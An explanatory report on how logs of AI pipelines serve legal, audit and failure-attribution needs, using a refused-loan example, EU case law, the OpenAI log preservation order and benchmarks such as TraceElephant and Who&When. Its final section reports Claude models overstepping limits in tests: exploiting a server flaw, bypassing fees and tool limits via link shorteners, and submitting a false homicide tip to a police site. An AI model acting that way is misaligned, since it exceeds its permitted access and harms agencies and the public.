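The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's finances too weak in an automated assessment. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result, and the agency cited trade secrecy.

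The Court held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

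Under this ruling, the bank couldn't meet its duty by sending the applicant the full trace of the loan run. It would have to use the trace to write a shorter explanation. The bank could follow the Court's suggestion, which would suit this case well, and tell the applicant that it would have granted the loan with an income of €3,100. But the log contains no run with that income, so the bank would have to test the statement by running step 3 again with that figure.

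The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and the bank might object that a loan officer made this one. An earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), weakens that objection because the Court treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in itself where the lender drew strongly on it. The bank's recommendation comes from its own pipeline rather than an outside agency, so the cases aren't identical, but the approval log would be important evidence. If officers had approved 9,990 of 10,000 recommendations, each within a few seconds, the bank would struggle to show that a person had really decided.

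### Which duties a log can meet

The table sorts the duties by what a complete log of the loan run could contribute. A log "satisfies" a duty if keeping it in suitable storage meets most of the rule's requirements. It "supports" a duty if it supplies facts that people must then use in an analysis, a notice or an explanation.

| Duty | Relevant records in the loan example | Role of the log | What else the bank needs |
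|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: record events | Times, versions, each step's output, errors, the approval | Satisfies | Written reasons for the choice of events |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6): keep logs | All of them | Satisfies | A retention schedule |
| AI Act, Article 21: give authorities access to logs | The trace and the texts stored under its hashes | Satisfies | A guide to the field names |
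| AI Act, Article 26(2): competent human oversight | Officer's identity, time of approval, hash of the letter | Supports | Training records, proof that officers may overrule the model |
| AI Act, Article 72: monitor performance | Incomes, refusals and model versions across runs | Supports | The monitoring plan and the analysis |
| AI Act, Article 73: report serious incidents | Affected runs, their times and versions | Supports | An assessment of the cause and the report |
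| AI Act, Article 86, and the GDPR: explain decisions | The €1,900, the rules, the recommendation, the approval | Supports | An explanation in plain language |
| Regulation B: give reasons for refusal | The ground "income too low" | Supports | The notice to the applicant |
| Regulation B: keep information used | Application, payslips, €1,900, lending rules | Satisfies | A retention period of at least 25 months |
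| SEC Rule 17a-4, for a broker | Letters sent and their approvals | Satisfies | Storage that meets the SEC's conditions |
| HIPAA audit controls, for a hospital | Who opened which patient file, and when | Supports | Regular reviews of the records |
| AI Act, Articles 11 and 18: technical documentation | Model and harness versions | Needs other documents | A description of the design, test results, the declaration of conformity |

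A single log can meet most of these requirements, but its contents need different retention periods. The bank might keep the application and the income for 25 months under one rule and delete purely technical events after six months under another. It can do this by storing each text separately from the trace, under its own hash.

### From log entries to audit evidence

ISO/IEC defines an audit as an assessment of objective evidence against set criteria. The log provides evidence, but the criteria must come from elsewhere. At the bank, one criterion is that an officer must approve every refusal before the letter goes out. This is a control, a measure meant to prevent or detect a particular failure.

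The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in its Auditing Standard 2201 for audits of companies' financial controls, separates the design of a control from its operation. An auditor first asks whether the control would work if everyone followed it, and then whether people did follow it. In the applicant's case, the officer doesn't see the payslips, so the approval step couldn't catch a misread income even if the officer always followed it. The auditor can find this weakness by reading the description of the pipeline, without opening any runs.

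The PCAOB lists four methods for testing a control's operation, which generally give increasingly strong evidence. The auditor can ask the officers what they do, watch them do it, inspect the records it leaves, or carry out the control again. The log is most useful for the last two. The auditor can inspect the log to check that the approved hash matches the letter that was sent and that the approval came before the sending. To repeat a control on the income figure, the auditor can add up the payslips and compare the total with step 1's output.

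An auditor looking for letters sent without approval should sample from the mailing service's list of letters, because the approval log lists only letters that were approved. PCAOB standards also require auditors who rely on a company's own information to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls over it.

Some checks can cover every record instead of a sample. Ordinary code can check whether each of the bank's letters has an earlier approval with the same hash, because the data being compared is structured. The auditor can then spend time on questions that need a person, such as whether a letter explains the reasons fairly to the applicant.

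A missing log can be evidence too. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, so it wouldn't help someone refused a loan. But if the maker of a medical pipeline deleted its logs early, it could find it harder to defend itself against a claim.

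### What a sample of runs can prove

Suppose the bank has handled a million applications. An auditor selects 300 runs at random, compares the payslips with the extracted income in each, and finds no errors. If a fraction *p* of all runs contains an error, the chance of finding none in *n* random runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the true error rate were about 1 per cent, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time. A clean sample of 300 therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the error rate. Among a million applicants, that result is still compatible with the pipeline having misread about 10,000 incomes. For any large clean sample, dividing 3 by the sample size closely approximates the upper bound.

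| Runs checked, with no errors found | 95% upper bound | Possible errors in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true number of runs with errors may be zero. A small sample will probably miss a rare fault. If 1,000 of the million runs contained an error, a sample of 300 would miss all of them 74 per cent of the time. If the auditor found one error in the 300, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6 per cent, or 16,000 runs.

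Gaps in the log also raise the bound. Suppose the payslips for six of the 300 runs are missing, so the auditor can't tell whether the income was right. Counting those runs as errors raises the bound to 3.9 per cent, but leaving them out would reward the bank for losing its records. Careless reviewers also weaken the result. If they notice only half of the errors in the runs they check, a clean sample of 300 rules out only error rates above about 2 per cent.

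An auditor who suspects a particular fault can learn much more by sampling only the people it would affect. Suppose 20,000 of the million applicants sent in several payslips, and step 1 misread one in ten of those applications, making 2,000 errors. A random sample of 300 from all the runs would have a 55 per cent chance of missing every error, while a sample of 300 from the group with several payslips would almost certainly find some. If the group sample were clean, the bound would be about 200 errors in the group. To select this group, the auditor needs a log that records how many payslips step 1 received.

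If the model vendor replaced the model for the last month of the year, a sample of 300 runs spread evenly over the year would contain only about 25 from the new version. Even if all 25 were clean, the new version's error rate could be as high as 11 per cent. If every record includes the responding model and the harness version, the auditor can draw a separate sample for each version.

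## Privacy, retention and deletion

An auditor can check 300 randomly chosen loan runs only if the bank has kept the payslips of all one million applicants, almost none of whom will ever complain. Each applicant runs some risk that the payslips will leak or that someone will use them for another purpose. The bank can reduce the risk by hiding or deleting parts of the log, but it may then lose evidence.

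### How one person's data spreads through a run

The applicant sent the bank a form and some payslips. By the end of the run, every step's record contains data about them.

| Step | Data about the applicant in the record |
|---|---|
| 1. Income extraction | Name, employer, pay and deductions on the payslips; the extracted income |
| 2. Rule retrieval | Details of the application, used as a search query |
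| 3. Recommendation | The form with the postcode, and the income, both sent twice because the first attempt timed out; the recommendation |
| 4. Letter | The recommendation and the draft letter |
| 5. Approval | The recommendation and the draft again, with the officer's identity |

Including the retry, the harness sent the vendor four requests. If the bank logs each one in both the harness and a gateway, and the vendor keeps its own log, up to 12 copies of these texts exist before anyone makes a backup. The texts can reveal more than the bank needs. For example, a German payslip shows church tax, which indicates the employee's religion, but step 1 needs only the pay.

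When an agent resends its history with each call, a payslip it reads in the first of 40 calls becomes part of all 40 contexts. Storing each segment once cuts the number of copies, but any summary or saved memory based on the payslip is new text. If a summary mentions that the applicant is on sick pay, a search for the payslip's wording won't find it. The bank can find these summaries and memories by following the lineage graph forward from the payslip.

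A log also brings together data that the bank otherwise keeps apart. Few employees are allowed to open the payslip archive, but every engineer who repairs the pipeline may be able to read its log. An intruder also needs to find only the log to reach data from several stores. In January 2025 the security company Wiz searched for exposed systems at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and within minutes found a database open to anyone on the internet, without a password. It held over a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories and secret keys in plain text. It also gave visitors full control, so an intruder could have altered the logs as well as read them. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

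### What the GDPR requires of a log

Article 5 of the GDPR allows the bank to collect personal data only for specified purposes. The bank must limit the data to what those purposes require (data minimisation) and must not keep data that identify people for longer than those purposes require (storage limitation).

Nobody knows in advance which run will matter, so an audit log seems to conflict with these rules unless the bank states specific purposes for it. A vague purpose such as "possible future use" would not help, because it would justify keeping everything forever. Suppose the bank's stated purposes are to answer complaints about credit decisions and to test whether step 1 reads incomes correctly. Each purpose justifies keeping every applicant's pay figures and the income step 1 extracted, but neither justifies keeping the church tax or giving engineers who measure response times access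 to any content.

The purpose also helps set the retention period. If applicants can bring claims for three years, the bank could keep the content of each run for three years after the decision and then delete it automatically. The AI Act's six-month minimum would still apply, but it doesn't by itself justify keeping personal data longer. Article 13 of the GDPR requires the bank to tell applicants the period, or how it decides on one, when it collects their data.

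Article 17 lets people demand erasure in several situations, such as when the bank no longer needs their data. But the right doesn't apply where the bank needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. The bank could therefore refuse to erase the loan run while a claim is still possible. The exception for legal claims covers only the data needed for the claim, so it would be hard to extend to a spare copy in a debugging tool.

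The refused applicant may want the bank to keep the data. Under Article 18, people can ask an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. The €1,900 figure is the applicant's best evidence, so deleting it promptly would mainly protect the bank.

The applicant can also demand that the bank correct inaccurate data. The bank should change the income in the customer file to €3,100, but overwriting the log would destroy the proof that step 1 had misread the payslips. Adding a new log entry that refers to the old one and gives the right figure would correct the record and keep that proof.

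Logs also contain data about staff. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his file. The EU Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the lookups, but not normally to the employees' names. The bank in the loan example should therefore be able to give an applicant the record of an approval without identifying the officer.

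### Hiding content and what it costs

The bank can combine several techniques, which differ in what they leave for an auditor.

| Technique | What it preserves | What it destroys or hides |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before writing | The order of steps and all other text | The removed text, permanently |
| Pseudonyms | Links between one person's records | The name, from readers without the lookup table |
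| Keyed hashes | Whether two values are the same | The value, and how close it is to another |
| Separate encrypted storage | All the content, for people with the key | Easy searching, and access for everyone else |
| Tiered retention | Recent content and older technical data | Older content |
| Deleting an encryption key | The trace, and proof that the stored bytes are unchanged | The content, permanently |

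Redaction gives strong protection because the data never reach the log. But if the bank removed the postcode only from the log, the auditor would see a context that the model never received and might conclude that the postcode could not have influenced the refusal. A marker such as "postcode removed" would prevent that mistake. If step 3 doesn't need the postcode, the bank should remove it before sending the request, so that the log matches what the model received.

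To pseudonymise the logs, the bank replaces the applicant's name with a random code and keeps the table matching names to codes elsewhere. An auditor can then follow one applicant through several runs without learning who they are. Someone who knows the applicant might still recognise them from their employer, pay and postcode. The GDPR treats pseudonymised data as personal data if someone can use additional information, such as the bank's table, to link it to a person.

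A plain hash doesn't hide a postcode, because anyone can hash every possible postcode and look for a match. A computer that calculates a million hashes a second can try all 100,000 possible five-digit postcodes in a tenth of a second. Monthly incomes in whole euros up to €20,000 take even less time. Combining the postcode with a date of birth from the past century gives about 3.7 billion possibilities, which would take that computer about an hour.

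Deleting text but keeping its hash creates the same problem. Suppose the bank deletes the €1,900 income from the record of step 3 but keeps the form, the lending rules and a hash of the complete request. Anyone with the remaining text can try different incomes until the hash matches.

A keyed hash prevents this guessing by people who don't have the secret key. Since the same postcode always gives the same result, an auditor can still count refusals by postcode and notice that one area has an unusually high rate. But the auditor can't tell whether that area is poor or borders another with many refusals. Someone who knows where most of the bank's customers live could also guess which hash belongs to that area.

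### Deleting the key while the chain still verifies

Erasure seems incompatible with a hash chain, because removing or changing an old record breaks verification. Encryption solves this if the bank applies it before it computes the chain. The harness encrypts the content *x*ᵢ of each entry with the applicant's key *k*, and the chain covers only the encrypted text *c*ᵢ:

*c*ᵢ = Encrypt(*k*, *x*ᵢ)

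*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *c*ᵢ).

To erase the applicant's data, the bank destroys the key *k*. Nobody can then read the income, but the encrypted text stays in place, so the auditor's software can still recompute every hash and get the same results. If the chain covered the hash of the original text instead, the guessing attack would still work after the bank destroyed the key.

The bank needs a separate key for each applicant, because deleting a key shared between applicants would erase all of their data. A million 32-byte keys take 32 megabytes. If different retention periods apply to the payslips and the recommendation, each needs its own key. The lending rules can stay under a shared key, so the bank stores them only once. The bank must encrypt all personal content from the start, including short outputs such as "Monthly income: EUR 1,900", which the example record for step 3 held in plain text.

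Deleting the encryption key doesn't work if a backup still holds a copy of the key, and it doesn't affect unencrypted copies of the text at the gateway, in the monitoring tool or with the vendor. The GDPR doesn't mention this method, and whether it counts as erasure will depend on whether anyone can still recover the text.

Deleting the key also gives a dishonest bank a convenient way to destroy evidence. The chain still verifies afterwards, whether the bank acted on a valid request or wanted to hide the €1,900. The log should therefore record who ordered each deletion, when, and under which rule, and a second person should approve each deletion. The auditor can then check the reason for the deletion, but can no longer compare the payslips with the income.

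Tiered retention limits such losses to older runs. Suppose the bank deletes the content of granted loans after six months but keeps refusals for three years. A year later, an auditor can still investigate an old refusal, but can't estimate the error rate for all the older applications, because the evidence of errors that led the bank to grant a loan has been deleted. The bank could check a random sample of incomes each month and keep the totals, which don't identify anyone, after deleting the payslips.

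### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can order a company to keep logs it was due to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations, often at users' request.

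In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. On 13 May, Wang noted in *Order* (2025) that OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without a court order, and directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or privacy laws might require it.

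The order affected many people with no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. The order did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also did not affect API customers who used zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

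OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed. If a European bank used the API without zero retention, OpenAI could therefore have held its applicants' data for months longer than the bank had told them.

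The two sides then disputed how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The publishers, jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), write that they asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later offered to search for the relevant conversations instead of producing all 20 million. Judge Wang rejected that offer, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Stein found that the earlier rulings had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

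OpenAI called the demand an invasion of its users' privacy. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* states that the company complied after removing or masking personal information and restricting how the publishers could copy the data. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data, and that limiting retention is a big part of data minimisation. His argument is a fair criticism of long retention, but the publishers' complaint was that OpenAI had deleted too much.

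The masking shows how redaction can ruin evidence. The first version OpenAI handed over, in December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. At a hearing, Judge Wang said this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI was able to supply a version with fewer redactions in January because it still had the unredacted text. A bank that redacts text before writing it to its log cannot restore what it removed.

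In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They also allege that it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order and so had to replace over a million already chosen for the sample. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

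Whoever is right, a bank can prepare for such an order by making it easy to suspend deletion for selected records. If the log is indexed by applicant, date and model version, the bank can offer to preserve the disputed runs and continue deleting the rest. If it can't tell which records are relevant, a court has more reason to stop all deletion. Archived logs also need to stay searchable, or the bank will bear the privacy risk of keeping them without being able to use them.

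### What model vendors keep

The bank also has to know how long its vendor keeps the requests. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's *API and data retention* set out these terms for their APIs:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse; one main interface also stores responses for at least 30 days by default | No prompts or answers by default, but 30 days for its most capable models |
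| Features that need storage | Conversations and uploaded files until the customer deletes them | Uploaded files until deletion or a set expiry; batch jobs for 29 days |
| Zero retention | Only with prior approval | On request, but not normally for its most capable models |
| Exceptions to zero retention | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material; models that OpenAI excludes for a particular customer after written notice | Flagged content, for up to two years; data the law requires it to keep |

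Anthropic's settings page lists 30-day retention as "standard", but its policy describes no retention as the default. The company advises customers to check their contracts. Zero retention also depends on which features a pipeline uses. If a developer moves the loan pipeline's model calls to Anthropic's hosted agent service, Anthropic keeps the session transcripts until the bank deletes them.

The 30-day rule for Anthropic's most capable models took effect in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt. By default no employee can read the stored text, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each access.

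Large banks wanted more control over their monitoring data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-industry security group spent months working with Anthropic on who should hold the data and the encryption keys, and when a person may look at the data. The resulting arrangement lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage under their own keys. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. OpenAI offers a version of zero retention that also requires customer-controlled storage.

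None of these vendor copies can replace the bank's own log. If an applicant complained after two months, a 30-day copy would already be gone, and the bank would have missed the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. The vendor's copy also covers only the model calls. Vendors keep abuse logs for their own purposes, so the bank can't count on getting a copy or on having one applicant's data removed early.

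Zero retention is better for the applicants' privacy, but it removes an independent check on the bank. If the harness falsified the record of step 1, the vendor would have no stored text to compare with it. The auditor could still look for missing calls, but could not verify that the model had output €1,900.

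## Finding the step that caused a failure

Even with a complete log, someone still has to identify the step and the component that caused the loan run to fail, a task researchers call failure attribution. A person can do this in minutes for a fixed chain of five steps. An agent's run can have more than a hundred steps, and programs that search such logs automatically still miss the right step about half the time or more.

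### Walking back from the wrong result

The auditor starts from the wrong result and follows the data back through the steps that used it:

1. Establish what the right result would have been.
2. Take the step that produced the wrong result, and ask whether its output was right for the input it received.
3. If it was, the fault came in with the input. Use the lineage to find the steps that supplied each part of that input, and check them in the same way.
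4. Stop at a step that turned correct input into wrong output.
5. Ask whether the run would have ended well if only that step had gone differently. If not, look for a further fault.

For the refused loan, the search goes like this:

| Step | Input in the log | Output in the log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Approval | Recommendation and draft letter | Approval | Fits what the officer saw; go back |
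| 4. Letter | Recommendation to refuse | Refusal letter | Right for its input; go back |
| 3. Recommendation | Form, €1,900, lending rules | Refuse, income too low | Right for its input; check where each part came from |
| 2. Rule retrieval | Details of the application | Current lending rules | Right; this branch ends |
| 1. Income extraction | Payslips that add up to €3,100 | €1,900 | Wrong output from correct input; stop |

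The logged reason for refusal is low income, and the auditor can check whether the rules allow the loan on an income of €3,100. If they do, correcting step 1 would probably have changed the outcome, but the auditor can test that only by rerunning step 3.

If the bank had logged only outputs, the auditor would probably have blamed step 3, because the refusal first appears there and the applicant can show that the stated reason is false. Step 1 produced an ordinary number, which the auditor can't check without the payslips. The outputs also don't show whether step 3 used that number or the income on the application form. The recorded input of step 3 does show this, because it contains the €1,900, labeled as coming from step 1.

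The inputs also help identify which component failed. Step 1's context contained all the payslips, so the model misread its input. If the harness had left one out, the model could have added up the rest correctly and still returned €1,900. The bank would then need to fix the harness, and a better prompt or a different model would not help.

### Which step counts as the cause

Most research uses a definition that Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write out formally. Let *Z* be 1 for a run that failed and 0 for one that succeeded. For each step *i* of a failed run, let *τ*ᵢ be the run that would have followed if step *i* had been correct and everything after it had unfolded from there. The decisive step is then

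*i*\* = min { *i* : *Z*(*τ*ᵢ) = 0 },

the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. The component at fault is whichever one acted at that step. In the loan run, the officer could also have saved the outcome by asking for the payslips at step 5, but step 1 comes earlier.

This definition assumes that one correction is enough. Suppose the rule search had also returned an outdated version of the lending rules, which required an income of €3,500 instead of the current €2,500. Correcting only the income to €3,100 would still leave it below the old minimum, and correcting only the rules would leave the wrong income of €1,900 below the current minimum. The bank would have refused the loan either way, so the formula identifies no step as the cause, even though the bank has two faults to repair.

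A second difficulty arises when one component is meant to check another. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component should catch a mistake and doesn't, the paper attributes the failure to that component, because the run could still have recovered until then. Suppose the bank added a step that compares each extracted income with the payslips, and that step failed to flag the €1,900. Liao and colleagues' formula would still select step 1, while Chen and colleagues' definition would select the new check.

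Either answer can be useful. An engineer who wants fewer misread payslips needs to know about step 1, and an auditor testing the bank's controls needs to know that the check failed. But the bank's procedure should state which definition it uses, because otherwise two reviewers can read the same log correctly and report different causes.

The step that caused a failure is often harder to identify in real runs than in the loan example. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked how much money someone could earn by collecting bottles, based on prices from Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly failed to find the prices. A validation agent then assumed a price, and the run ended with a wrong answer. The benchmark labels the assumed price as the decisive failure. But the validation agent would have had no reason to assume a price if the lookup had worked,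 so the failed lookup seems to fit the definition too.

Experienced developers also disagree about what caused a failure. Chen and colleagues had three of them label failed runs independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The developers then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. Researchers score automatic methods against these final labels, so some answers marked wrong may be ones that a developer initially preferred.

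### What a full trace adds

Chen and colleagues used these labels to build TraceElephant, a benchmark they published in April 2026. It contains 220 failed runs from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent. In Captain-Agent, a controlling model assembles a new team of agents for each task. In Magentic-One, a central agent directs a fixed team. SWE-agent is a programming agent whose planning and tool-use parts count as separate components. Chen and colleagues recorded the runs with a gateway between each system and its model, and added the agents' settings, the design documents and the code.

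They then tested how well a model (GPT-4o by default) could find the decisive step. Their best method for reading a finished trace gave the model tools to list the outputs of all the steps, open the input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. The model identified the right component in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent, averaged over the three systems. Re-running parts of the failed run raised the share of correctly identified steps to 33.3 per cent.

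The more useful result for anyone designing a log comes from a test in which Chen and colleagues withheld parts of the trace:

| What the model could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata (task, settings, design, code) | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Outputs only | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 76 per cent comes from comparing the full trace with outputs only. Accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.30, which means the model found the right step in 13 more runs out of every hundred. Naming the component depends less on the inputs, probably because the outputs already reveal much about each agent's role.

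These figures come from a model released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to what today's models can do. The comparison between logs is more reliable because the model and the runs stayed the same and only the available records changed.

The model received the correct answer to each task, or the results of the software tests, before it looked for the fault, which made the test easier. Without this information, it found the right step in 26.1 per cent of cases. An auditor handling a complaint usually has similar information, such as the applicant's true income, but one reviewing runs that nobody has complained about does not.

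The score is also far below Shah and Kathrotia's, but they planted their faults, whereas the failures in TraceElephant occurred naturally in systems that other people had built.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The model located 8 per cent of the early decisive steps, 19 per cent of the middle ones and 52 per cent of the late ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a wrong assumption may cause no visible trouble until much later, whereas a late failure often leaves an error message or a contradiction close by. Most of the decisive steps in Magentic-One and SWE-agent came early in the run. The misread payslip was also an early mistake, made in step 1, and nothing looked wrong until the refusal.

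Xia and colleagues found a related pattern in a different set of logs. Several methods often attributed failures to agents that check results or retrieve information late in a run, where earlier mistakes first become visible. These agents did cause many of the failures, which may explain some of the attributions. Still, an investigator who uses a model to search a log should be suspicious when it picks the step where the problem surfaced.

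### Progress on logs that contain only outputs

Most automatic methods have been compared on an older benchmark, Who&When, released in 2025. It has 184 logs of failed runs, each marked with the responsible agent and step. Of these, 126 are short logs from Captain-Agent and 58 are from Magentic-One, most of them much longer. The logs include each agent's output but not its input. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 per cent of cases a developer couldn't reliably find the fault from such a log, so even an excellent method's answers would sometimes be guesses.

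The first methods asked a model to find the mistake by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. In the figures Liao and colleagues give, going step by step worked best, finding the right step in 6.9 per cent of the long logs and 17.8 per cent of the short ones, or about 14 per cent of all 184 logs. Choosing a step at random scores 4.2 and 19.1 per cent, so these methods were hardly better than guessing.

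Liao and colleagues' own method, EMFA, reached 32.8 and 50.0 per cent in October 2026, also with GPT-4o. It follows much the same path as the auditor in the loan case, and then goes over the path again in the other direction:

1. From the user's request alone, a model works out what a successful result would have to contain. It then finds the step at which the failure became visible, usually the final answer.
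2. The model divides the log into subtasks and draws an arrow wherever one step used information that another had produced.
3. Starting from the visible failure, the program follows these arrows backwards and keeps only the steps that could have contributed to it.
4. The model then reads those steps in their original order. It marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on or changed it, and where one of them corrected it.
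5. Separately, the model looks for loops in which agents kept trying the same thing without progress.
6. The errors and the loops each yield up to two suspects. For each suspect, the model judges whether a small repair at that step would have saved the run, and it picks the most likely one.

In the loan run, the backward pass would trace the refusal back to the €1,900 figure, the rules and the payslips. The forward pass would mark step 1 as the source of the error and steps 3 and 4 as carriers. The forward pass matters because a log can contain mistakes that a later step corrected, and a reader who blamed the earliest mistake would often pick one of those.

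Liao and colleagues tested how much the tracing contributes. When the model picked suspect steps by reading the log directly, and the final judgement was left unchanged, accuracy fell to 19.0 per cent on the long logs and 29.4 per cent on the short ones. Without the search for loops, accuracy on the short logs fell to 33.3 per cent. EMFA's lead over the previous best method, CHIEF, is much smaller than these differences. CHIEF scored 29.3 per cent on the long logs and 45.6 per cent on the short ones, which puts EMFA ahead by two long logs and five or six short ones.

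Because Who&When doesn't include each step's inputs, the model in EMFA has to infer which step used which information, and it can infer a link that never existed. Recorded lineage would remove this weakness. EMFA also doesn't rerun anything to test its final judgement, so the claim that a repair would have made the run succeed is the model's opinion.

Newer models may make many of these specialized methods unnecessary. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to five recent commercial models without any special method. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long logs and GPT-5.6 Terra on the short ones.

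| Method | Right step, long logs | Right step, short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Step-by-step reading (2025) | 6.9% | 17.8% |
| CHIEF | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Five commercial models, asked directly | 25.0–39.3% | 42.9–52.4% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Its percentages correspond to 28 long and 63 short logs, about half of the benchmark, so Opus 4.8's lead over EMFA amounts to roughly two logs. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, and recent models may have seen parts of it in training. Even so, asking a 2026 model directly appears to work about as well as the best elaborate method built on a 2024 model. Liao and colleagues did not try EMFA with any of these five models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

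Zheng and colleagues argue instead that larger models are not consistently better at the task, and that the needed information is often present inside a model but missing from its answer. To show this, they trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier identified the right step in 47.6 per cent of the short logs, while the best prompting method identified it in 14.3 per cent. The comparison favours the classifier because it had learned from labelled examples of the same kind. Size made little difference among the small models, but all five commercial models did far better than they did. A bank that uses a vendor's model cannot use such a classifier, because it has no access to the model's activations.

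A shortlist of suspect steps may be more practical than a single answer. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small specialised model to rank all the steps by how likely they are to have caused the failure, which took well under a second on the short logs. Its first choice was right in 29.6 per cent of the short logs and 23.0 per cent of the long ones. In versions tuned for the purpose, the right step was among the first three in 64.8 per cent of the short logs and 35.1 per cent of the long ones. The short-log result is less impressive than it sounds, because one random guess was right about 15 per cent of the time in this test, so three different guesses would succeed about 45 per cent of the time. Three guesses would succeed only about 14 per cent of the time on the long logs, where the ranking would save a reviewer much more reading.

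None of these scores would justify correcting an applicant's file or blaming a supplier based only on a program's finding. A program can suggest which step to check first, but the reviewer then has to check that step's input and output, which takes little time if the log contains both.

### Records that nobody had read

All these methods start with a run that someone already knows failed, but an organisation can hold the record of a failed run for months without knowing that the run failed.

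Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes actions Claude models took on real websites and servers during tests and the company's own work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, bypassed tokens and fees that protected data, and used link shorteners to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and rated the real-world impact as minimal.

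On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic did so on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

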